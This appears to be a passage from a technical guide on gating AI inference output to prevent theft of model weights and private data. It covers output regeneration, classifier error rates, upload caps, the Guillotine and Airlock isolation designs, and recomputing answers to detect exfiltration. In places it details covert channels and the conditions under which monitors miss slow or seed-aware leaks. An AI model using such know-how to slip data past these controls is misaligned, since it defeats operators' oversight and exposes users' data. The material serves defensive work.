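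The bug can be hard to see in the code. *Automated Detection, Exploitation, and Elimination of Double-Fetch Bugs using Modern CPU Features* (2017) gives the example of a kernel that measures a string in shared memory and then copies it. If another program lengthens the string between those two steps, the copy overruns the space the kernel set aside. The paper also notes that analysing source code does not find every such bug. A compiler can also turn a single read in the source into two reads in the finished program.

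A gate's designer can avoid most of this risk by splitting the work between two processes. The first is very small and only copies data out of the staging buffer. The second checks the copy and has no access to the staging buffer, so a programming mistake cannot make it read the original.

An engineer trying to make the system faster may consider the extra copy wasteful. *Towards (Really) Safe and Fast Confidential I/O* (Lefeuvre, Chisnall and colleagues, 2023) argues that existing interfaces between confidential VMs and untrusted hosts fail to provide both safety and speed. The conflict between safety and speed is mild for a chatbot's answers because they take so little time to copy.

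### Rebuilding the message

An output that passes the check may still contain bits that the check ignored. For example, if a model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and the accelerator writes each token number in four bytes, each number needs only 17 of the 32 bits. Suppose the gate ignored the other 15 bits when converting the output to text but forwarded the original bytes. A 300-token answer could then carry about 560 bytes of hidden data, and 18 tokens would be enough to carry an AES-256 key.

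The gate removes this space by building a new response instead of forwarding the original. It reads each number, rejects any that is 128,000 or higher, converts the numbers to text itself, writes the text into the new response, and fills in the other fields. NIST recommends this method, which it describes as parsing data into a normalised format and regenerating them. It rates the method among the most effective ways to stop attacks and many kinds of data theft. The gate can also remove invisible characters and replace unusual encodings of a letter with the standard one.

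The parser reads input that an adversary may have written, so a bug in it could give the adversary control of the gate. The parser should therefore run without network access or permission to write to the outgoing area. NIST similarly asks that the process that moves data from one set of filters to the next be as simple as possible and not examine the content.

Rebuilding does not change an answer's words, and the choice of words can also carry information. A compromised server could hide model weights in ordinary-looking responses, and Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues propose verifying the model's computation to detect this (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, 2025). Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr have a trusted server recompute many answers, then combine the evidence from them (*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, 2026). On four models,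 their method detected the simpler of two attacks within a median of 6 to 14 responses. It missed some slower leaks across 250 responses, and they note that such leaks could still carry small secrets.

### What each check can get wrong

The third step can check several properties of the output. Each kind of check can release or block output by mistake.

| Check | What it can wrongly release | What it can wrongly block |
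|---|---|---|
| Destination | A secret sent to an approved machine that passes it on | A response to a legitimate machine with a new address |
| Size | Any secret smaller than the limit | An unusually long answer |
| Format | A secret written as ordinary text | Valid output after a software update changes its layout |
| Signature | Anything signed by an approved program that an intruder controls, or with a stolen key | Valid output after a key expires |
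| Classifier's verdict | A leak that differs from its training examples or is in code | Harmless text that resembles a leak |
| Person's approval | A leak that the reviewer overlooks or does not understand | Harmless output that the reviewer finds suspicious |

The first four checks apply exact rules, so the same input always gets the same verdict. An engineer can test the limits, for instance with one message at the maximum length and another one byte longer. These checks protect weights much better than private data, because a short message to an approved user can have a valid format and signature and still contain another patient's diagnosis.

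Classifiers and people can judge meaning, but they make mistakes, and the operator has to measure how often. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, a model that screens text for harmful content. A version with about a billion parameters missed 3.5 per cent of cases in one test. In another, it scored 81.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms. These tests concern harmful text, so a classifier that looks for medical records could do better or worse. Someone who tries many wordings would probably get text past the classifier more often than in these tests.

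Small error rates matter at the scale of a public service. Suppose a service produces a million answers a day, of which 100 contain private data. A classifier that missed 3.5 per cent of those 100 would let three or four through. If it also wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of the harmless answers, it would hold back about 5,000 of them.

Reviewing those 5,000 answers by hand, at a minute each, would take about 83 hours, or a day's work for ten people. Reviewing all million answers in a day would take more than 2,000 people. NIST recommends human review, alongside the filters or instead of them, where software cannot fully automate the decision. Requiring a person to approve every release is more practical for rare and valuable outputs, such as a finished model leaving the protected zone.

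Using several checks helps if they fail in different ways. Two classifiers that each miss 3.5 per cent of leaks would together miss about 0.12 per cent if their errors were independent. Their errors probably would not be independent, because developers often train classifiers on similar examples. NIST asks for independent filters with different code, and for filters arranged in series, so that each message has to pass through all of them. It also asks operators to block encrypted data or decrypt it before checking, and counts any encoding that the filters do not recognise as encrypted.

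Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice on moving data between zones with different levels of trust. Its guidance, *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), warns against relying solely on one appliance between two networks and recommends controls along the data's entire path.

An IOMMU and a locked-down DPU can ensure that only approved output reaches the network, but none of the hardware in earlier sections makes the approval decisions more accurate. If a classifier approves a patient's record by mistake, the hardware will let the record out.

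### Text or raw scores

The check depends heavily on what the accelerator outputs. For example, a 300-token answer from a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens takes up about 1.2 kB as text, at about four characters a token, and about the same as token numbers, at four bytes each.

Some serving systems instead copy the raw scores to the host, where software picks each token. Each step produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. At two bytes a score, that is 256 kB per step and 76.8 MB for the whole answer, 64,000 times the size of the text.

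A size limit that allowed 76.8 MB per answer would do little to protect weights, because an intruder could send out 140 GB in about 1,800 answers. At 1.2 kB per answer, the same theft would take about 117 million answers. A classifier trained on text also could not check the scores.

The token should therefore be chosen before the output reaches the network side of the gate. The simplest way is to choose it on the accelerator, so that the staging buffer receives only token numbers. The gate could also accept the scores and choose the token itself, which would give the accelerator less control over the exact wording. At 50 tokens a second, the gate would then have to read 12.8 MB a second for each user, or 12.8 GB a second for a thousand users. PCIe could carry this, but the gate would need far more computing power than it needs for text.

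Some services give users the scores of a few likely tokens along with the answer. For these services, the gate's format should fix how many scores it sends and how precisely it rounds them.

### Holding an answer or streaming it

A model that generates 50 tokens a second takes six seconds to generate a 300-token answer. If the gate holds the whole answer until it has checked it, the first word arrives about six seconds late. If the gate streams each token as soon as it is ready, the user sees the first word almost at once, but the gate releases the beginning of the answer before it can check the end.

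*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes the same choice for services that screen for harmful text. Most existing detectors judge complete answers, so the service has to delay the text or withdraw it after users have seen some of it. The paper proposes a monitor that reads each new token and can stop the answer partway through. To train it, the researchers built a set of 29,000 prompts and responses with labels on individual tokens, because training only on complete answers does little to prepare a monitor to judge fragments.

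StreamGuard, the classifier from *Predict, Don't React*, instead estimates how harmful the likely continuations of a partial answer would be, so it can stop the answer before the harmful part appears. Forecasting may work less well for secrets. The words "the password is" give some warning, but a name from a medical record can appear in the middle of an ordinary sentence.

A gate can also hold back a fixed number of the latest tokens and check them together with the earlier text. The table ignores the time the check takes and assumes that the check detects a problem when it reads token 200.

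| Tokens held back | Delay before the first word, seconds | Tokens already sent when the check stops the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 199 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 175 |
| 50 | 1 | 150 |
| 300 (the whole answer) | 6 | 0 |

Holding back 25 tokens would be enough to stop a ten-digit patient number, if the check recognised the number soon after its last digit. It would not stop a secret spread over the whole answer, such as a password spelled out by the first letters of successive sentences, because most of the password would have been sent before the pattern was clear.

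Whether the gate should stream output or hold it until it is complete depends on what the gate protects. If the aim is to prevent the theft of weights, streaming is acceptable, because the size of the output matters much more than its meaning. If the aim is to protect private data, holding the whole answer is justified, because nobody can withdraw a diagnosis, for example, once it has left. When an AI agent produces commands for other machines, the gate can stream the agent's explanations but should hold each command until it is complete, because the first half of a command may look harmless and the receiving machine cannot use it without the rest.

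Streaming also gives the accelerator some influence over when each packet leaves. An operator who worries about covert channels would have to combine streaming with traffic shaping such as IOValve's.

### Guillotine's separate processor cores

The release procedure works only if the workload cannot interfere with the gate. In *Guillotine*, Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025) propose new processors that would physically separate the two. Their design is for AI models that might try to escape. In it, a trusted component called a mediator checks each of the model's requests and carries out the acceptable ones.

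A Guillotine machine has separate processor cores for the model's code (model cores) and the mediator (hypervisor cores). Each kind has its own memory and caches, and no wiring connects the model cores to the mediator's memory. This separation avoids most of the timing leaks that shared caches cause.

Model cores have no direct access to network cards, drives or GPUs. To send a message, the model's code writes a request to memory shared with the hypervisor cores, then interrupts one of them. That hypervisor core checks whether the request is reasonable. If so, it operates the network card itself and puts the result in the shared memory. The hardware limits the rate of interrupts, so the model cannot overwhelm the hypervisor cores with them.

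Because the region is shared, a model core could change a request after the mediator checks it. Mickens and colleagues do not discuss this risk, but the mediator could copy each request before checking it, as in the release procedure. It could also pause every model core during the check, because hypervisor cores can stop model cores and inspect their memory.

Guillotine separates detecting a dangerous model from isolating it. A misbehaviour detector, which Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box, classifies the model as safe or dangerous. The hardware then applies one of six levels of isolation, which range from normal operation to destroying the machine and include cutting off all the model's devices. The detector is part of the trusted system, so if it wrongly classifies a model as safe, the rest of the design will not correct the error.

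If the mediator's software fails an internal check, or the hypervisor cores lose contact with the administrators' console, the machine goes offline, which includes physically disconnecting its cables. It takes three of the seven administrators to tighten the isolation and five to relax it. An ordinary gate could use the same voting rule for changes to its filters.

Guillotine is a proposal with no prototype or measurements, and it would need new chips. It treats a GPU as a device, so the mediator would have to handle every request to it, and a language model makes many such requests for each token. The paper does not estimate the resulting delay. It also does not explain how to confine the GPU's own DMA, for which a builder would still need an IOMMU or something similar.

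### Airlock's second virtual machine

*Airlock* (Abdollahi and colleagues, November 2026) has a working prototype that supervises an AI agent from a second confidential VM. The two VMs exchange data through memory that trusted firmware makes inaccessible to the host and every other VM. The firmware also prevents the agent's VM from sharing memory with the host.

When the agent tries to open a connection, the request goes through this region to the supervisor, which checks the destination and the type of web request against the user's policy. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor opens the connection from its own network interface. The agent has only fake passwords and access keys, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in approved requests. An agent that found another way onto the network therefore could not use the user's accounts.

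The agent can change what it has written to the shared region at any time. For network connections, the supervisor's kernel copies each packet out of the region before the supervisor reads it, so the agent should no longer be able to alter the data being checked.

Two VMs normally notify each other through the host, which adds delay and lets the host see when they communicate. *Airlock* has the firmware deliver the notifications instead. In a test of 50,000 exchanges, this reduced the median round trip from 38.5 to 9.9 microseconds.

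Throughput was 51 to 70 per cent lower than in a single VM, at 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits a second. Small messages were not slower. A 64-byte message and its reply took 30.9 microseconds, against 35.3 in a single VM, and the two designs took about the same time at one kilobyte. Even at the lowest throughput, a gate that handles text could receive about 400,000 answers a second, at 1.2 kB each. If the gate received raw scores, the same connection could serve only about 40 users at 50 tokens a second.

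Abdollahi and colleagues also ran 12 agent tasks six times each. The average time rose 7 per cent, from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds. The agents spent most of that time waiting for the language model, which ran on OpenAI's servers, so the slower connection had little effect.

Recording a release before making it adds delay. *Airlock* sends its log records to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection must wait for the ledger to confirm its record, which took 259 milliseconds on average and added 3.8 seconds to a typical task. File operations do not wait, so an intruder who took over the supervisor could erase the last few seconds of their records. The log gets an entry every ten seconds even when nothing is happening, so an auditor can distinguish an idle agent from a broken log.

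A chatbot's gate could include one such wait per answer, but one per token would be too slow. For a streamed answer, the gate could log the start before sending anything and add a fingerprint of the full text at the end. If the text is private, the log should not contain it, because anyone with access to the log could read it.

No processor with Arm's CCA was on sale, so Abdollahi and colleagues tested the prototype's functions on an emulator and measured its speed on a development board that imitates CCA in software. They expect real hardware to be faster. Moving the design to Intel's or AMD's confidential VMs would need those companies' cooperation, and the team considers AMD's harder to support.

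Their guarantees also do not cover physical attacks or denial of service. An agent that cooperates with the host could still signal to it through the settings of its virtual devices, or by competing for shared parts of the processor. Guillotine's separate cores would prevent much of the signaling through the processor. *Airlock* checks a request's destination more than its contents, so a secret in a permitted request would get through unless the operator added a content check.

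*Airlock* would need changes before it could supervise a VM with its own GPU. The tested agent used a model on remote servers, so its VM had no accelerator. NVIDIA's confidential mode uses a bounce buffer in memory shared with the host, which *Airlock* forbids. A GPU with TEE-IO would therefore fit the design better.

Abdollahi and colleagues propose moving the supervisor to a DPU. The credentials and the log would move with it, and the host's processor would no longer have to do the supervisor's work. They point to Sentry, NVIDIA's security architecture for the BlueField-4, as a step in this direction.

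## Limiting how much can leave

A cap on outbound volume can protect model weights even if a classifier misses a leak or an intruder takes over the gate and can approve anything, provided that the intruder cannot change the cap. The cap does not depend on recognising the data, so if a link carries one megabit a second, a thief can send at most one megabit of data a second through it, even if the data are encrypted or look like ordinary answers. The timing of messages can leak a little more, which traffic shaping such as IOValve's is meant to limit.

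A cap protects model weights much better than it protects passwords or patients' records, because only the weights are far larger than a service's normal output. The same is true of a size limit on single answers.

### Calculating the leak time

The shortest time in which a secret can leave depends on two numbers:

leak time = size ÷ permitted rate

Storage sizes are usually measured in bytes and network rates in bits, so the designer first multiplies the size by eight to convert it to bits. A model's weights that take up 1 TB are 8 trillion bits. The table compares this with the sizes of smaller secrets.

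| Secret | At 100 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB of weights | 80 seconds | 93 days | 254 years |
| 140 GB of weights | 11 seconds | 13 days | 35 years |
| 2 kB patient record | 0.16 microseconds | 16 milliseconds | 16 seconds |
| 32-byte encryption key | 2.6 nanoseconds | 0.26 milliseconds | 0.26 seconds |

Lowering the rate further does not protect small secrets. A limit of one kilobit a second is too slow to send even one user's answer at 50 tokens a second and four bytes a token, yet a key would still leave in about a quarter of a second. RAND notes that algorithmic insights can also leak through low-bandwidth channels such as conversations or a visible screen.

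Even for weights, delay helps only if the operator notices the theft in time or the model loses its value before the transfer ends. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks that take days or weeks, and leaks so slow that the stolen model may no longer be worth having. A cap can stretch a leak of the first kind to days or weeks, which gives an incident-response team a chance to stop it.

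### Setting the rate from what users need

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot at the same time, each receiving 50 tokens a second at four bytes a token. The service has to send 200,000 bytes a second, or 1.6 Mbit/s. At that rate, 1 TB would take 58 days to leave.

This figure covers only the tokens, so the position of the cap matters. If the service streams each token separately, with the 200 bytes of formatting that Cankaya and colleagues estimate, the same 1,000 users need about 80 Mbit/s, and 1 TB could leave in 28 hours. The operator should therefore place the cap between the machines that hold the weights and separate front-end servers, which turn the tokens into web responses and encrypt them. The formatting then never crosses the capped link, and the front-end servers hold no weights. Putting many users' tokens in each packet also keeps the overhead from network headers small.

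Sending each token number in 17 bits instead of 32 would lower the required rate to 0.85 Mbit/s and raise the leak time to 109 days.

Other kinds of output need a higher cap. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured traffic between two servers to find out whether a bandwidth limit could prevent large-scale training while allowing a company to serve models. At one image every two seconds, traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, three and a half times what the 1,000 text users need. Short videos produced less traffic because each took longer to generate. Raw scores would need a far higher cap than images.

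### What shortens the leak time

The 58 days are an upper limit for that service, because they assume that the thief has to send the full 1 TB through a single exit at exactly the rate users need. A more careful estimate is:

leak time = (size ÷ compression factor) ÷ (number of exits × rate per exit × share the thief can use)

A thief may be able to compress the weights before sending them, so the operator should base the calculation on a size several times smaller than the original files.

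The number of exits matters because ten servers with separate caps can each send a different tenth of the weights. If each server may send 1.6 Mbit/s, the ten together can send 1 TB in less than six days. Data centres that hold copies of the same model also count as separate exits. The operator therefore needs to cap the total, which requires a complete inventory of the paths out.

| Conditions | Time for 1 TB to leave |
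|---|---|
| One exit at 1.6 Mbit/s | 58 days |
| Weights compressed to a quarter of their size | 14 days |
| Cap set at twice the average need | 29 days |
| Ten exits, each with its own 1.6 Mbit/s cap | 5.8 days |
| All three together | 17 hours |

Operators usually set a cap above the average need so that the service can handle busy periods. The spare capacity is especially useful to a thief, because using it slows nobody down and so prompts no complaints. With a cap of 3.2 Mbit/s and average use of 1.6 Mbit/s, a thief using only the spare capacity could take 1 TB in 58 days.

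A daily quota removes most of this headroom. The users in this example need about 17.3 GB a day. If the operator keeps the 3.2 Mbit/s cap for busy moments but adds a quota of 20 GB a day, only 2.7 GB is left over, and a thief who avoided disrupting the service would need about a year. Taking the whole quota would shorten that to 50 days, but every user would lose service during that time.

### The dispute over commercial traffic

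The required rate grows with the number of users, while the model stays the same size. With a million people using the chatbot at once, the service would need 1.6 Gbit/s, enough to send out 1 TB in 83 minutes. When Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) appeared on the forum LessWrong, the main dispute was over whether a cap can protect a large commercial service.

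Greenblatt compared a model's size with all the output it would send over its lifetime. If the output were smaller than the model, even a thief who controlled every outgoing bit could not get the whole model out. One reason to expect the two to be similar in size is that a company that expected its best model to generate far more tokens than it was trained on would do better to spend more on training a stronger one. Also, most of the tokens a model processes are in the prompt, which does not have to be sent back out.

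Greenblatt imagined GPT-6 having 100 TB of weights and writing a short book for every person on Earth, or about 800 trillion tokens. At four bytes a token, the output would be 32 times the size of the weights. Greenblatt therefore proposed compressing it by keeping a copy of a weaker model on each side of the boundary. Both copies make the same predictions about the next token, so the inner side has to send only enough information to correct them. The company must use a weaker model whose theft it could tolerate.

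In an experiment by Fabien Roger with small models, this method needed less than one bit per token. At one bit, the 800 trillion tokens would take up as much space as the weights. At a tenth of a bit, they would take up a tenth of that space, but Greenblatt thought the method was unlikely to reach that rate unless developers also trained the stronger model to be predictable.

One commenter objected that popular services have too many sessions for this to work. A thief who could get 128 bytes out in each session would need 550 months to steal a 0.64 TB model at 10 million sessions a month, but only 5.5 months at a billion. Greenblatt replied that total output was still likely to be comparable to the size of a company's most capable model, and acknowledged that the method depends on this assumption.

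The reply is weaker for models that are small and popular. Greenblatt's post cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company's models generated about 100 billion words a day. At roughly six bytes a word, that is 600 GB, so a cap that allowed this much text would let 1 TB out in less than two days. According to a later comment under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the strategy was somewhat less compelling because companies had begun to release smaller models. The comment adds that reasoning models write many tokens that users never need to receive, which makes the strategy more compelling.

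Greenblatt put the chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft that doesn't involve a physical break-in at about 25 per cent, and the chance that they would be a useful line of defence at about 60 per cent. The second estimate seems easier to defend because, even if total output exceeds the size of the model, a thief would have to take over a large share of that output for a long time, and users would probably notice their answers getting worse. Greenblatt also suggested regularly rearranging the weights in ways that do not change the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen in different weeks would not fit together.

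Anthropic adopted a form of the idea the following year. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold its model weights. Anthropic considered these more experimental than its other new security measures. It reported that introducing them had forced it to learn how data left its systems, which had already helped it detect and respond to threats. It expected to lower the limits over time until stealing the weights before someone noticed would be very difficult. It also saw the controls as preparation for possibly moving weights to networks with no outside connection.

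Anthropic did not publish the rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how much time its limits provide. The safety level was also meant to stop criminals and ordinary insiders, but not the most capable states. Rinberg wrote in a summary of the November 2025 paper on checking model output that Anthropic "has adopted upload limits". One of Rinberg's co-authors works at Anthropic, but the summary doesn't include a figure either.

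### Where to enforce the cap

An operator can enforce a cap in the DPU, in a network switch or by using a link that cannot go any faster.

| Place | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rate rule on the DPU | Easy to adjust, and can count each server's traffic separately | Anyone who controls the DPU can remove it, and each DPU counts only its own traffic |
| Rate rule on a switch | Can cover all servers behind one port, and lies outside the servers | Anyone who controls the switch's management system can raise it |
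| Physically slow link | No software can raise the rate | Growth requires new hardware, and the link must be the only exit |

A rate rule relies on a counter that gains allowance at the permitted rate, up to a maximum, and loses some with every outgoing byte. When the allowance runs out, the device delays or drops packets. With an allowance of 200 kB a second and a maximum of 2 MB, the most that can leave over any period is 2 MB plus 200 kB for each second of that period. Another counter can enforce the daily quota. Both counters must keep their values through a restart, or an intruder could get a new allowance by restarting the device. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite a 2026 prototype by Amodo that uses DPUs to limit bandwidth in this position for a single server tray.

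Greenblatt recommended a cable whose data rate is physically limited, as protection in case monitoring and every other restriction failed. A 10 Mbit/s link would need about nine days to carry 1 TB, and a 1 Mbit/s serial line would need about 93 days. An ordinary port set to a low speed would not give this protection, because an administrator could raise the speed again. The limit should apply only to outgoing data, because machines inside need to receive prompts, software and new models. Greenblatt suggested separate cables for incoming data that cannot carry anything out. Ordinary network protocols send acknowledgements back to the sender, so such a cable would need a different protocol.

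Loading a model is easy to overlook when designing a cap. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests, normal text generation stayed well below their proposed limit of 1 megabyte a second, but loading the model beforehand exceeded it. A storage server inside the capped boundary can send the weights to the accelerators over a fast internal link that doesn't cross the boundary. If the server is outside, someone can steal the weights from it at full speed.

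An alarm for high traffic cannot replace a cap because it may go off too late. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor took a reading every 15 seconds and averaged the readings over five minutes. An uncapped 100 Gbit/s link could send out 1 TB in 80 seconds, long before the first average was complete.

For high-value weights, the best arrangement is probably a slow link to cap the transfer rate and a DPU or switch to enforce a daily quota. The operator can then adjust the quota as demand changes, and a mistake in the settings cannot raise the rate above what the link can carry.

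### Weight Enclaves in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft makes a hardware cap one of its central protections for weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe a network with no outside connections, where a company would develop its most sensitive models and run them internally. Within that network, Weight Enclaves hold the models and every system that needs direct access to their weights, including those for training, fine-tuning and inference. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only approved software, and uses accelerators that meet the draft's hardware requirements.

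Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave for the rest of the company's network. According to the draft, this is the limit that still holds when other defences fail or nobody detects the theft. The draft also calls for monitoring traffic volumes and patterns, which could reveal an attempt while the limit slows it down.

Thiergart and colleagues write that this depends on the protected models being substantially larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Otherwise, their draft requires other controls. To keep the output small, they advise processing results inside the enclave first. A system there can remove a model's reasoning, combine results or extract only the information that someone outside needs. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-token answer, removing the reasoning reduces the outgoing data by a factor of 34. The enclave could also send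 out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would then carry out.

Enclaves at different sites may not have a direct network connection, and transfers above the limit have to travel on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. By Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures, copies of a 671-billion-parameter model exchange about 1.3 TB of updates at every step of ordinary training, which would take 78 days at 1.6 Mbit/s. Methods that synchronise less often send much less data. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test with an 8-billion-parameter model, one such method reduced the total traffic of a training run from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, which would still take nearly six days at 1.6 Mbit/s.

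Under the draft, organisations should set their own rate limit according to the size of the model and the threat they face. The draft lists the specific thresholds among its open questions. The leak-time formula gives a starting point. Suppose a company has 1 TB of weights in each of two enclaves, assumes that a thief could compress them to 250 GB, and wants a theft to take at least a year. The two enclaves together may then send about 63 kbit/s, or 32 kbit/s each. At four bytes a token and 50 tokens a second, each enclave could send only 20 streams of text at a time. A company with hundreds of researchers would have to process most output inside the enclave or accept a shorter leak time.

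### Recomputing answers to detect theft

A cap limits how much leaves, but a compromised server could still use part of the permitted traffic to carry stolen data. Inference verification reduces the part it can use without detection. In the version that Rinberg and colleagues propose, a trusted system recomputes a sample of answers and looks for differences that normal operation cannot explain:

1. A log that the inference servers cannot alter records each prompt and answer, the version of the model and the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during generation.
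2. A separate verification server selects some of the answers at random. The selection has to stay secret, or an intruder could tamper only with the rest.
3. The server runs the approved model over the prompt and the finished answer together. It can process all the tokens in parallel, which Rinberg and colleagues estimate is three to five times as efficient as generating them one by one.
4. Using the seed, it works out which token the model should have chosen at each position and compares it with the token the user received.
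5. It scores each difference by how likely it is to have an innocent cause, and the security team investigates those that are hard to explain.

Innocent differences occur because accelerators may add the same numbers in a different order when they are busier, and rounding then changes the result slightly. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues found that 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens differed in honest traffic, depending on the model. Between 41 and 87 per cent of complete answers contained a difference, so an alarm for every difference would be useless.

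The sample can be small if the tampering is widespread. A service that sends 1 TB of text a day in 2 kB answers produces 500 million answers a day. If a thief had altered 1 per cent, a random check of 100,000 answers would include about 1,000 altered ones.

In their November 2025 paper, Rinberg and colleagues tested the method with 500 prompts on each of four models with between 3 billion and 30 billion parameters. They calculated how much information could pass in the choices their verifier would accept, rather than guessing what a thief would do. For the largest model, this was less than 0.5 per cent of what an unchecked server could send, so a theft of a 1 TB model that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in its list of contributions, a large difference for a team investigating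 alarms on millions of answers.

Verification and a cap reinforce each other. If the 200-fold reduction applied in full to the chatbot with 1,000 users, the leak time would rise from 58 days to about 32 years. The full reduction requires every byte on the capped link to belong to an answer that the verifier might check, so the gate has to reject everything else. The log, the verification server and the random selection must also be trustworthy, and no other channel can be open. The verification server needs its own copy of the weights, so it must be inside the same boundary. Recomputing would not help if the approved model itself had learned to reveal its weights, because the recomputed answer would match.

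Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine evidence from many answers. The October 2026 paper by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues addresses this with a running score. The score rises when answers contain more hard-to-explain differences than honest traffic did during calibration, and falls when they contain fewer. The method raises an alarm when the score reaches 200 times its starting value. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1 per cent however long monitoring lasts, as long as the prompts, model and serving software remain similar to those used for calibration. If any of these change, the operator may have to calibrate again.

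The method quickly caught the simpler of the two attacks tested, in which the thief did not know the random seed. Results were much less consistent when the thief did know it. The table shows some of these results, from 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting.

| Model | Leak rate, bits per token | Streams detected within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
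| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two models are mixture-of-experts models, and their honest traffic contained more of the differences that are hard to explain, which made stolen data easier to hide. Keeping the seed from anyone outside the serving system would therefore help, as would reducing the rounding differences between the inference servers and the verifier.

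Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also ran the 2025 scoring rule on the same traffic, raising an alarm at the first token it classified as dangerous. Against the thief without the seed, it detected none of the attacks and raised a false alarm on every honest stream. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed using the rule that way, but it shows that the rule is not ready to serve as an alarm by itself.

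For a service with 1,000 users, the leak that went undetected on Qwen3-30B-A3B would carry about 1,500 bits a second, so leaking 1 TB would take 167 years. With a million users, it would take 61 days. Leaking a 32-byte key at the same rate per token would take only about 8,400 tokens, or 28 answers of 300 tokens each. The test does not show whether the method would still miss the leak after millions of answers, and calibrating with more than the 125 answers used here might make the method more sensitive.

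## Testing the gate and recognising its failures

Mistakes that open a path around a gate rarely interrupt the service, so they can go unnoticed until someone tries to get data out. NIST control SC-7(10) requires organisations to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency they choose. Someone who did not build the gate should run these tests, because builders tend to check only the paths they remembered to close.

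### A published validation and its gaps

Cisco (2026) describes the validation of an AI system in an Atlanta laboratory with ten servers and 16 NVIDIA GPUs. The case study separates the controls that the team had tested from those it had only installed. The design has five nested boundaries that stolen data would have to cross, but the outer two were not yet working. The firewall was in the rack but not configured, and a temporary bypass was in place.

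Cisco's engineers sent harmless and malicious prompts to inspection software on local hardware and confirmed that it told them apart, but they did not record what left the site. For a gate, the most important gap is this lack of independent egress capture, which means recording outgoing traffic with equipment outside the system under test. The case study's summary still marks as validated the claim that only policy data and metadata leave. The tests support only the weaker claim that inspection happens locally, since software can inspect a prompt locally and still send a copy elsewhere.

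The team also had not tried to break its rule that blocks all network traffic by default. The sample policy in the case study blocks traffic with two empty rules, one for incoming and one for outgoing. An empty rule matches no traffic in Cilium, the network software that Cisco used, so everything stays blocked, but in the standard Kubernetes policy format it matches all traffic and allows it through. A reviewer could easily confuse the two formats, but attempting one connection in each direction would show whether the policy blocks traffic.

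Cisco argues that its layered defence "holds by design" even before the team has finished such tests. That argument should not count towards passing an acceptance test, which is meant to find differences between the design and the machine.

### Running the acceptance test

The tester needs the path inventory, administrator access, and a recording machine that neither the host nor the gate controls. The server should hold no real weights or customer data. The steps are:

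1. Turn the server off and on again, so that any setting that does not survive a restart is gone.
2. Start recording traffic on every network cable.
3. Compare the live hardware and settings with the inventory.
4. Have the accelerator write markers inside and outside the staging buffer.
5. Try to connect to a test address that no rule allows.
6. Overload the gate, then stop its checking program.
7. Search the recordings for markers and for packets missing from the gate's log.
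8. Reopen one path on purpose and confirm that the test finds it, then close the path again.

The last step checks that the test can detect a leak. If a marker leaves through the reopened path and the search does not find it, the earlier clean results are not evidence that the gate works.

For the comparison, the tester should start from the hardware and look up each PCIe function, port and cable in the inventory. Anything without an entry is a finding, even if nobody uses it. Each GPU server in Cisco's laboratory had four 400-gigabit network cards for traffic between GPUs, which the team had installed but not configured. An inventory based on the working network could easily omit these cards, although the four in each server could together carry 1.6 terabits a second.

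The tester should read each setting from the device that enforces it, because a configuration file shows only the intended setting. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the boot log on AMD servers shows the default domain type, which is "Translated" when remapping is on, and whether Linux uses "lazy mode" (deferred invalidation). The tester should check the accelerator's own domain type separately.

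### Writing outside the staging buffer

Linux includes a test, written by Matlack (2025, *vfio*), that shows whether a machine can survive stray DMA. It uses VFIO, a framework that lets an ordinary program control a PCIe device through the IOMMU. As a control, the program first maps 1 GiB of memory for the device, has the device copy data within it, and checks the copy. It then requests copies from and to an unmapped address. Another part of the test alternates valid and invalid copies to confirm that the device still works after the invalid ones. According to the message introducing the test series, *vfio*, the tests use real devices and simulate nothing in the kernel, so they also exercise the IOMMU's driver.

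A driver by Du (2026), in *vfio*, can run this test on NVIDIA GPUs. It uses the GPU's Falcons, which are microcontrollers that can do DMA. Each transfer can move at most 256 bytes, which is plenty for a marker. Williamson (2026), in *vfio*, accepted the driver in July for Linux 7.3, after tests on nine graphics cards, the newest from the H100's generation. Du, in *selftests/vfio*, says that Blackwell and newer GPUs may need more work because of their firmware. Operators of those GPUs may therefore need another tool.

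A pass is weak evidence of how the live service is configured, because the program sets up its own IOMMU domain and can therefore pass on a server that normally runs the GPU in passthrough mode. Matlack's code also does not read the IOMMU's fault log, and it ignores the device's own result for the invalid copies because not all devices report them as errors.

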